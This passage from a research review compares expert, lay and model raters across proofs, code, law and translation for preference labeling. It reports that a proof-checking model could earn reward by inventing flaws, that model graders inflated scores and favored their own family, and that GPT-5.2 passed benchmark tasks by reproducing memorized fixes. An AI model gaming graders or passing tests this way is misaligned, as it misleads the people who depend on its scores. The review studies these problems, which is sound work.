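This gives p = 5%. Correct proofs make up 43% of the corpus. If the double-graded proofs have the same mix, chance alone would produce agreement of about 51%, and kappa is roughly 0.80.

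The 5% estimate may be too low because it assumes the judges err independently. If both judges overlook the same subtle gap, their shared error counts as agreement. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, which suggests that both judges sometimes missed one. Both may also have seen the same list of possible problems from o4-mini, although the researchers found no sign that the lists biased them toward that model's verdicts.

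Agreement looks much lower on a finer scale. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same grade out of seven to 58% of the proofs. Their grades were within one point for 85% and within two for 94%, and weighted kappa was 0.76. Many of their differences may have been about how many points to deduct for an error rather than whether the error existed. Such differences usually wouldn't change a preference label when one proof deserves a 6 and the other a 2, but they often would when the proofs deserve a 6 and a 5.

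A majority vote is a poor way to combine verdicts on a proof, because many disagreements come from missed errors. A real flaw in an essential step makes a proof invalid, even if two of three graders miss it. If three graders each catch a certain flaw 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will catch it about 90% of the time, but at least one grader will catch it about 99% of the time. It is better to collect every objection and then check whether each is valid. Without that check, one mistaken grader could cause a sound proof to be rejected.

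### Where model graders match the experts

Early in 2025, language models were poor substitutes for the human judges. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a verified solution. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini awarded points for unjustified reasoning and inflated some scores up to 22-fold. The human judges gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 of 42 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. The newer o4-mini graded more like the humans but gave solutions by OpenAI models 41.3% more points.

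Within months, better models had caught up with human judges on simple verdicts. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the majority of five verdicts was used. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. If the human labels have a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, GPT-5's error rate would be about 6% for a single verdict and 5% for the majority.

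Other results from the same year look much worse, partly because researchers measured different things. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it to score 14 models on two sets of 30 problems. Its average score for each model correlated with the average human score at 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set. But when models sorted individual proofs into four categories from incorrect to correct, without a reference solution or grading guidelines, the best one agreed with the experts on only 54.0% of them. The averages also hid many mistakes, because a grader that scores some proofs too high and others too low can still rank models correctly.

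In *MathNet* (2026), four model graders scored Claude Opus 4.5 on 35 Olympiad problems, and their scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%. Their average was 46.0%, close to the human experts' 46.8%. For GPT-5 the gap was larger, with the model graders averaging 87.1% and the experts giving 76.8%. Such graders may be good enough to compare two models, but a reward model learns from individual verdicts.

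Models also made different mistakes from people. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and caught 79% of wrong ones, much like the lenient rater above. Weaker models accepted nearly every step, and Llama 3.3 70B caught only 10% of wrong ones. One model accepted a general claim that the proof had established for only one input. Another time, it approved a proof by cases that left out a case. The annotators caught both errors.

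The teaching assistants' study found the opposite pattern. The model often identified real mistakes but took off more points than the assistants, and it flagged shortcuts that the course allowed. It matched the graduate assistants' grades for solution quality only 67% of the time. Some of this difference comes from differing standards, since readers who know how to fill a logical gap may accept it.

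In more recent work on detailed grading, models still agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026, and weighted kappa with the expert grades stayed below 0.70 even when the models had the marking scheme and a correct solution. Without those aids it was 0.53 at best, compared with 0.76 between the experts. The tests included Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the strongest current models may do better. On easier material, *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found that good model graders already correlated with human grades on 65 questions at least as well as two human experts did with each other.

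### From grading proofs to grading critiques

A model grader that learns from expert scores can give the right score for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to check proofs. Experts first scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The model then wrote a critique and a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's. It could therefore get full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and missing the real one.

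Shao and colleagues then had experts score the critiques as well, judging whether the flaws each critique identified were real and justified the score it gave. They trained a second model to reproduce these judgments, and the checking model now earned a high reward only if the second model also rated its critique highly. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. That increase may partly reflect the checking model learning to write critiques that the second model rates highly, rather than better critiques.

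The researchers then used both models to automate the labeling. The checking model wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the second model reviewed those that reported a flaw. If enough of the harshest critiques proved valid, the proof received the score those critiques gave it. If the models found no valid flaw, it received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. This method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

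In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgments well. Human experts still graded the finished model's best competition proofs. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. The experts' work therefore moved from labeling every proof to designing the criteria, judging critiques at the start and checking the results at the end.

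### What proof checkers replace

A proof checker such as Lean can test whether each step follows and label it without a rater, provided that a person or model has written both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that trains models to judge steps using formal verification tools instead of human labels.

In 2025, models still had serious difficulty writing proofs in a formal language. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary-language proofs for almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems, while the best formal model they compared it with solved less than 19% of the benchmark those problems came from. Progress has been fast since then. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can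 develop a singularity in finite time. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that the system took 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean.

The checker verifies the theorem as written, which may not be the one the writer had in mind. For example, there is a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. A formal version might instead say that for every point, some continuous function has no derivative there. This weaker statement is easy to prove, because a function with a single corner at the chosen point is enough. Lean would accept the proof, and only a reader who understood the original question would notice the mismatch.

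Definitions can cause the same problem in proofs thousands of lines long. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) asked other Lean users for feedback on a 9,250-line formal proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. According to the post, the proof contained no unproved assumptions or placeholders for missing proofs. But it started from Washburn's own framework, called Recognition Science. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the framework's definitions, but an expert still has to decide whether those definitions match what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory.

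Checking what a result covers also matters when nobody doubts the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the claim in the published paper and Lean files was narrower than the one in the announcement. Someone had to compare the formal theorem with the public description to find this, because Lean checks only the theorem.

A checker also can't judge whether a result is important. It would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept a solution to a famous problem. It can't determine who deserves credit, either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how the Navier–Stokes announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. According to Smithsonian Magazine, two people were already working on the problem when OpenAI gave it to its agents.

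## Programmers judging code

Running a program gives less certainty than checking a formal proof, but it works on ordinary code, and no one has to restate the question in a formal language. It also leaves more for a human rater to judge.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that looks up customers by name in a database. One answer pastes the user's input straight into the database command. The other sends the name separately, so the database can only treat it as text. Both work for a name like Smith, and a lay rater, who sees two similar blocks of code, has to go by the explanations around them. A programmer who reads the logic will notice that a visitor could type a fragment of database code instead of a name and make the first version list every customer. The programmer could also run both versions on the name O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the first. Someone who knows the project might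 add that it already has a function for this.

Automatic tools can do part of this work.

| What a programmer checks | Automatic substitute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Tests that run the code on chosen inputs | Inputs nobody thought to try |
| Whether existing features still work | The project's older tests | Features without tests |
| Speed | A count of processor instructions | Slowness on inputs outside the measurement |
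| Security | Static analyzers, which search code for known kinds of flaw | Flaws that match no known pattern |
| Readability | Linters, which enforce rules on layout and naming | Whether the structure makes sense to a reader |
| Fit with the project | The project's own linting rules | Duplicated work, or code that will be hard to maintain |

Researchers disagree about which of these properties have a checkable best answer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists efficiency, complexity and conciseness as preferences without one. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) treated efficiency as checkable and measured it by counting instructions.

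### How often developers pick the better program

Liu and colleagues had 18 software developers, almost all with more than two years of programming experience, compare pairs of short programs in which one was better by an objective measure. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority verdict was used. The reference answers came from tests for correctness and from static analyzers for security. A tie counted as half right, so the last column below, calculated from the other figures, shows how often the developers were right when they picked one program over the other.

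| Better program in terms of | Pairs | Score | Undecided | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers did worst on security. They rarely preferred the vulnerable program, but they mostly saw no difference between the two, and none of them reported low confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalist programmers may lack the specialized knowledge this judgment requires. Several language models of the time did best on security, scoring above 95% on the same pairs, but none scored above 69% on correctness.

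The developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes judging each pair, and about 9 minutes when the question was about efficiency or security.

Experienced programmers also make mistakes if they only read the code. For *CoSQA+* (2024), a dataset that matches search queries to code, three developers with three to five years of professional experience wrote and ran test programs for 1,000 query-code pairs. Human annotators who did not run tests agreed with the resulting verdicts 89.1% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a model-based agent that ran tests.

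Model judges that only read code have done much worse on harder problems. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), older models compared correct solutions to APPS problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. They preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, possibly because of slight differences in style. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 31% to 71% when it could execute the code. Comments can also mislead a judge. When Liu and colleagues left comments in the programs instead of removing them as they normally did, their own small models became 6% to 10% less accurate at judging correctness.

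### Developers checking the tests

Before tests replace a rater, someone has to check that they are fair. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, models try to fix problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The tests, which the models never see, come from the developers who originally fixed each problem. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

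The original developers wrote these tests for their own solution, so a test may require details that nobody else would choose. One task was based on a report that an option in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, had no effect. The test required a warning that the option was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. Three developers judged each task separately, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions, with some overlap.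 OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified.

As in grading proofs, discarding a task whenever one developer objects also removes sound tasks. If each of three developers wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time, independently of the others, this rule discards about 27% of the sound tasks.

Even with this strict rule, many flaws survived. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

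- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the description did not require. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
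- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks had a serious flaw that three developers had failed to flag. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because models are especially likely to fail a task with unfair tests. The developers seem to have shared an error, since a name like "get_annotation" seems natural to anyone who has seen the original solution. More reviewers reading the same material might have overlooked it too. Unlike the 2024 developers, the auditors knew which tasks a much stronger model kept failing.

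OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the software version that introduced it. A model can therefore pass the tests by reproducing the original fix from its training data, and a rater reading the code could not detect this.

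OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little and would let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The engineers may have been more perceptive or just stricter, but there was no reference answer to settle which.

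### Working code that a project would refuse

Even a fair test checks only what the code does. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the standard open-source projects use to decide whether to accept a change into their code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main feature. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, while the original developers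 had taken about 1.3 hours per task from scratch.

The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, the developers who decide what to merge. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

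The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted had an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

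Maintainers made some of these rejections because of style or the project's conventions, which the tests did not assess. In others, they caught errors that the tests had missed, where the submission broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem.

The maintainers' verdicts are an imperfect reference, because they rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated those patches as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of their objections were probably minor. Standards may also have changed since the original decisions, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so the differences between projects could reflect the strictness of individual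 reviewers as much as that of the projects.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A check of 27 tasks found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but OpenAI's audit suggests that such errors are common on the tasks models find hardest. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback. METR does not claim that models cannot meet the maintainers' standards.

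### Taste among experienced programmers

Programmers disagree about which of two programs is better even when both work. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The two programs in each pair differed in comments, readability, computational complexity or how far they split the work into separate functions. Three people rated each pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

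Two ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points. If both raters had chosen ratings at random, the expected difference would have been 1.94. For pairs that differed in their comments, the average was 1.93. The comparison is rough because it assumes that raters used all six points equally often, but it suggests that programmers had little shared taste in comments.

These raters could see the differences between programs. To take part, they had to identify, without a mistake, which programs had more comments, were more complex or used more separate functions. In the toy model, this is the case where C is close to zero and only the weights differ. Mokhova and colleagues also surveyed 25 programmers, who said that the importance of these qualities depended on the requirements of the company and project. A rater who sees two isolated programs has to guess those requirements,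 which a maintainer would know.

### What specialist labels did for a reward model

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has far higher agreement. Scale AI recruited the software engineers who judged its 8,857 code comparisons, which cover 14 programming languages, and their weighted kappa was 0.897. Expertise can't explain the figure, because agreement on the general prompts, which required no such background, was 0.896. As with HelpSteer2, the team filtered out outlying labels and disputed comparisons. Code raters were also told to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, which gave them a common standard that Mokhova and colleagues' raters did not have.

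Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the data. The table shows how often some of these models picked the correct program on the code sections of two benchmarks.

| Labels used for training | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| General only | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics only | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Multilingual only | 66.8% | 59.5% |
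| General, science and mathematics, and code | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 63.7% | 54.8% |

Labels from people with science degrees produced a better judge of code than labels from software engineers on both benchmarks, although the science graduates had flagged and skipped any task that required real programming. Wang and colleagues think this is because both benchmarks measure only correctness, while their raters also considered comments and style.

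In some RM-Bench pairs, across all subjects, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The reward model trained only on code labels was right on 52.2% of these pairs, barely better than chance, while the one trained on multilingual labels was right on 80.0%. When the better answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one, the code-trained model was right on 94.0%. The engineers may have had good reasons to prefer well-commented code, but the reward model seems to have learned a cruder preference for longer and more elaborate answers.

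The labels looked more useful when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model. Its coding score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0 with the reward model trained on general, science and code labels, but only to 57.6 with an earlier NVIDIA reward model. The larger gain might reflect the value of specialists on realistic programming tasks, where style also matters. But the new data also had longer conversations, answers from different models and over three times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, any of which could have helped.

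NVIDIA did not collect lay labels for the same code comparisons, so its data can't isolate the effect of expertise. No published study seems to have had laypeople, students and professional programmers judge the same pairs of programs. Liu and colleagues' developers described themselves as intermediate to advanced in Python, but the published scores combine them. Wen and colleagues' trained model misled students, but those students judged different programs, one at a time, so their error rates can't be compared with the developers'. The size of the gap between lay and professional raters on code is therefore unknown, even though code is one of the easiest subjects in which to measure it.

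## Lawyers, translators and other professionals as raters

Researchers can't test legal advice by running it, as they can with a program, and most advice never reaches a court. To measure laypeople's mistakes in law, they would therefore need lawyers to supply the reference answers. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how willing laypeople in Britain were to act on advice from lawyers and from a language model, which is easier to measure.

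### Laypeople and legal advice

The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a British legal advice forum. Three lawyers, one of them a co-author, each answered the questions in their own specialty. ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, answered all 18. Participants from Prolific saw one answer at a time, nine from the lawyers and nine from ChatGPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

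| Average confidence in acting on the advice | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice. The difference was small, but if individual differences follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT the higher average rating. When the researchers named the source, people were almost as willing to act on the lawyers' advice, although the statistical evidence for this change was weak.

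In a third experiment, 110 other people judged who had written each answer. Given one answer from each source, they would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length can't explain the preference. They were also harder to read on a standard index. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

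They didn't check the accuracy of the advice either, so a preference for ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a mistake. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking traffic orders for a particular road. Both answers sound like law, and a reader who doesn't know the statutes can't tell from the text which one applies.

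Lawyers who reviewed chatbots' legal advice found many problems with it. Ryan and Hardie, in *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, report significant errors in chatbots' answers to common legal problems. According to the Open University, where both teach, they put six typical questions from its free law clinic to four early chatbots. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, a 2026 study, attorneys found problems with chatbot advice on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. Many of their objections concerned omissions, such as other legal options, the risks of the options presented and questions about the client's circumstances. Lay readers may have particular trouble noticing these omissions, since they would have to know what a lawyer would have asked.

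No published study seems to have had lawyers and laypeople rate the same legal answers, so it is unknown how often laypeople misjudge them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court are the least able to detect a model's errors, especially when an answer supports a mistaken legal theory they already held. This argument is plausible but not based on measurement.

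### Lawyers comparing legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well lawyers tell better work from worse. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of 30 pieces of legal work, such as a client email or counterarguments to a brief. The reference answer was the quality level they had told the model to produce, so it didn't depend on another panel's opinion.

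The 51 practicing lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three drafts in pairs or scored each one against a rubric written by other legal experts. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores, with ties counting as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

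The lawyers' 66.9% looks low for experienced professionals, but the reference answers are uncertain. The researchers made the differences subtle on purpose, and a model told to write "excellent" work may not always produce a better draft. The lawyers also agreed only moderately with each other. An individual lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the drafts.

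The drafts intended to be better also tended to be longer. In 300 follow-up comparisons, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker draft to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, lawyers would pick the intended winner among equally long drafts only about 56% of the time. Preferring longer drafts may not be a bias, since covering more exceptions takes more words. But a reward model could learn to favor length from experienced lawyers as well as from crowdworkers.

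The rubrics did worse partly because the drafts often scored the same on them. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. For example, if a rubric gives a point for mentioning a deadline, two drafts that mention it both get the point, even if one explains the consequences better.

High agreement between lawyers can also be misleading. For *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three legally trained annotators compared 500 pairs of answers, and at least two of them gave the same label 96.0% of the time. If they had three options, at least two would have agreed 78% of the time by choosing at random. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.615.

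In *LAiW* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese legal models, legal experts agreed more about answers to the public's questions than about court-style reasoning. The paper suggests that they judged the answers to the public more on fluency than on legal logic, which would mean that their legal training mattered less on the task where they agreed more.

### Writing criteria for law and finance

Professionals can also write down what a good answer must contain, and developers now buy these criteria. For *PRBench*, a Scale AI benchmark, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The legal contributors held a law degree, and those in finance needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience.

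Each expert wrote a question based on real work, then 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria with weights from −10 to +10. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. If the positive weights total 25, an answer that earns 17 points but has a fault weighted −5 scores (17 − 5) / 25, or 48%.

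A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automatic check screened for criteria that were vague or combined several requirements. Finally, experts who had not written the task judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

Experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts judged which criteria the answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met, and their kappa was 0.589. This isn't directly comparable to the 93.9%, which isn't corrected for chance, and a reviewer who sees a finished criterion may accept it unless something is clearly wrong. Still, the two figures suggest that lawyers and financiers can accept a requirement and then disagree about whether an answer meets it.

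OpenAI's o4-mini, an inexpensive model, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts. It applied criteria written by professionals about as consistently as a second professional would have.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) derives preference labels from rubrics written by legal annotators. A model scores answers to open-ended questions against the rubric, and a person checks the resulting pairs. The benchmark keeps only pairs where the person and the automatic score agree. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes any pair where a lawyer disagreed with the score because the rubric lacked something important.

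### Translators and crowdworkers on the same sentences

Translation offers a better test of expertise than law, because researchers have had professionals and crowdworkers rate the same translations on the same scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from a 2020 machine translation competition. It covered ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some human translations.

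Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and gave each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning | 5 |
| Minor imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

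A sentence with one major and two minor errors would get 7 points, and lower is better. A punctuation mistake can also count as a major error, as in the researchers' example of "Let's eat, grandma" without the comma.

Freitag and colleagues also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6 to separate the effect of expertise from that of the marking method. One set came from crowdworkers and the other from a different group of professional translators. The table shows where four of the translations ranked.

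| Translation | Official competition | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, one of two human versions | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP system | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| English to German, paraphrased human version | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English to German, Tencent system | 6th | 4th | 6th | 7th |

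Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. One of the human translations was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing human translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, while professionals can see that a freer translation is correct.

The next table gives a rough estimate of how much expertise mattered by correlating each full ranking with the professionals' error-based ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

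| Ranking | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official competition | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Professionals produced nearly the same rankings with a simple scale, so the marking method made almost no difference. Expertise seems to have mattered a great deal for Chinese-to-English translation, but much less for English-to-German, where the crowdworkers were close to the professionals.

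Lack of expertise also can't fully explain why the official English to German ranking was poor. Researchers and translators did the rating, yet the official ranking matched the professionals' ranking less well than the crowdworkers' ranking did. The competition used a different scale, collected less than one rating for every two segments, and had raters judge different documents for different systems. Any of these could have distorted the ranking.

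The estimate for Chinese to English has its own weaknesses. Each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from a crowdworker, and the crowdworkers' averages for all ten translations fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so chance could have changed some of the translations' ranks. The reference also came from translators, so other translators may have matched it partly because they applied the same standards. The translators who marked errors also differed in strictness, with their average penalties for Chinese-to-English translations ranging from 3.50 to 6.27.

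Having raters mark errors may matter more for individual labels than for rankings. On single segments, the two professional methods had a Kendall's tau correlation of only about 0.5, so, leaving ties aside, they would put two segments in the same order about 75% of the time. Averages over more than a thousand segments hide such differences.

The value of professional raters also depends on how good the translations are. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdsourcing used older systems, and their findings might not hold for better ones. A crowdworker can recognize a garbled sentence but may not notice when a fluent one changes the meaning.

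### Reasons behind experts' choices

Rankings don't show why raters preferred an answer. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked 13 experts in seven fields, including law, economics and biology, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions and write a paragraph explaining each choice. People wrote some of the answers and GPT-3 generated the others. The experts had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and spent 15 to 30 minutes per question.

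Xu and colleagues analyzed 50 explanations that experts gave for their choices and 50 by crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups.

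The two groups judged different questions and answers, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. But the difference in length doesn't explain why the crowdworkers cited conciseness more often. They may have relied on what they could judge, since they could check claims against source documents but knew little about what an answer had left out.

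The results for individual fields are based on very little data. The only law expert preferred GPT-3's answer to a human one in nine of ten comparisons, which is weak evidence about lawyers in general. In the fields with several experts, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what experts value rather than to mistakes.

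Evidence from dietetics and mental health also suggests that lay raters differ systematically from experts, not just through random noise. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users agreed with a model judge 80% of the time in both fields, more often than subject experts did. Random noise alone should have made lay users agree with the judge less often than experts did. Telling the model to judge as an expert increased its agreement with the experts and reduced its agreement with lay users to 76%.

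### Professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest collection of professional judgments. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and its contributors include lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience and averaged 14. The graders also worked in the relevant occupation, but the paper does not report their experience separately.

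For 220 of the tasks, graders saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces of work. A first review took 109 minutes on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Two human graders agreed 71% of the time on whether a model's work was better than a professional's. If one chose a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half agreement. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other more often on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

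Experts comparing research reports agreed at a similar rate in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was highest in law and regulation, at a moderate 0.503, and lowest in the arts, at 0.348. Reports on law may contain more claims that an expert can verify.

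Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals to review cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human expert. In about 23% of their ratings, the reviewers preferred the model's work. If every pair had a right answer and graders erred independently, 71% agreement between graders would mean each grader was wrong about 18% of the time. But the graders also considered style, format and appearance, so some may have disagreed without either being wrong.

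## Whether expertise makes labels more accurate or only different

Two GDPval graders could disagree about style without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether the figures in a financial report add up, one of them has made a mistake. Experts' labels can be more accurate than non-experts' only if there is something the labels should match, so a developer first has to decide what that is.

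### Three views of what a label is for

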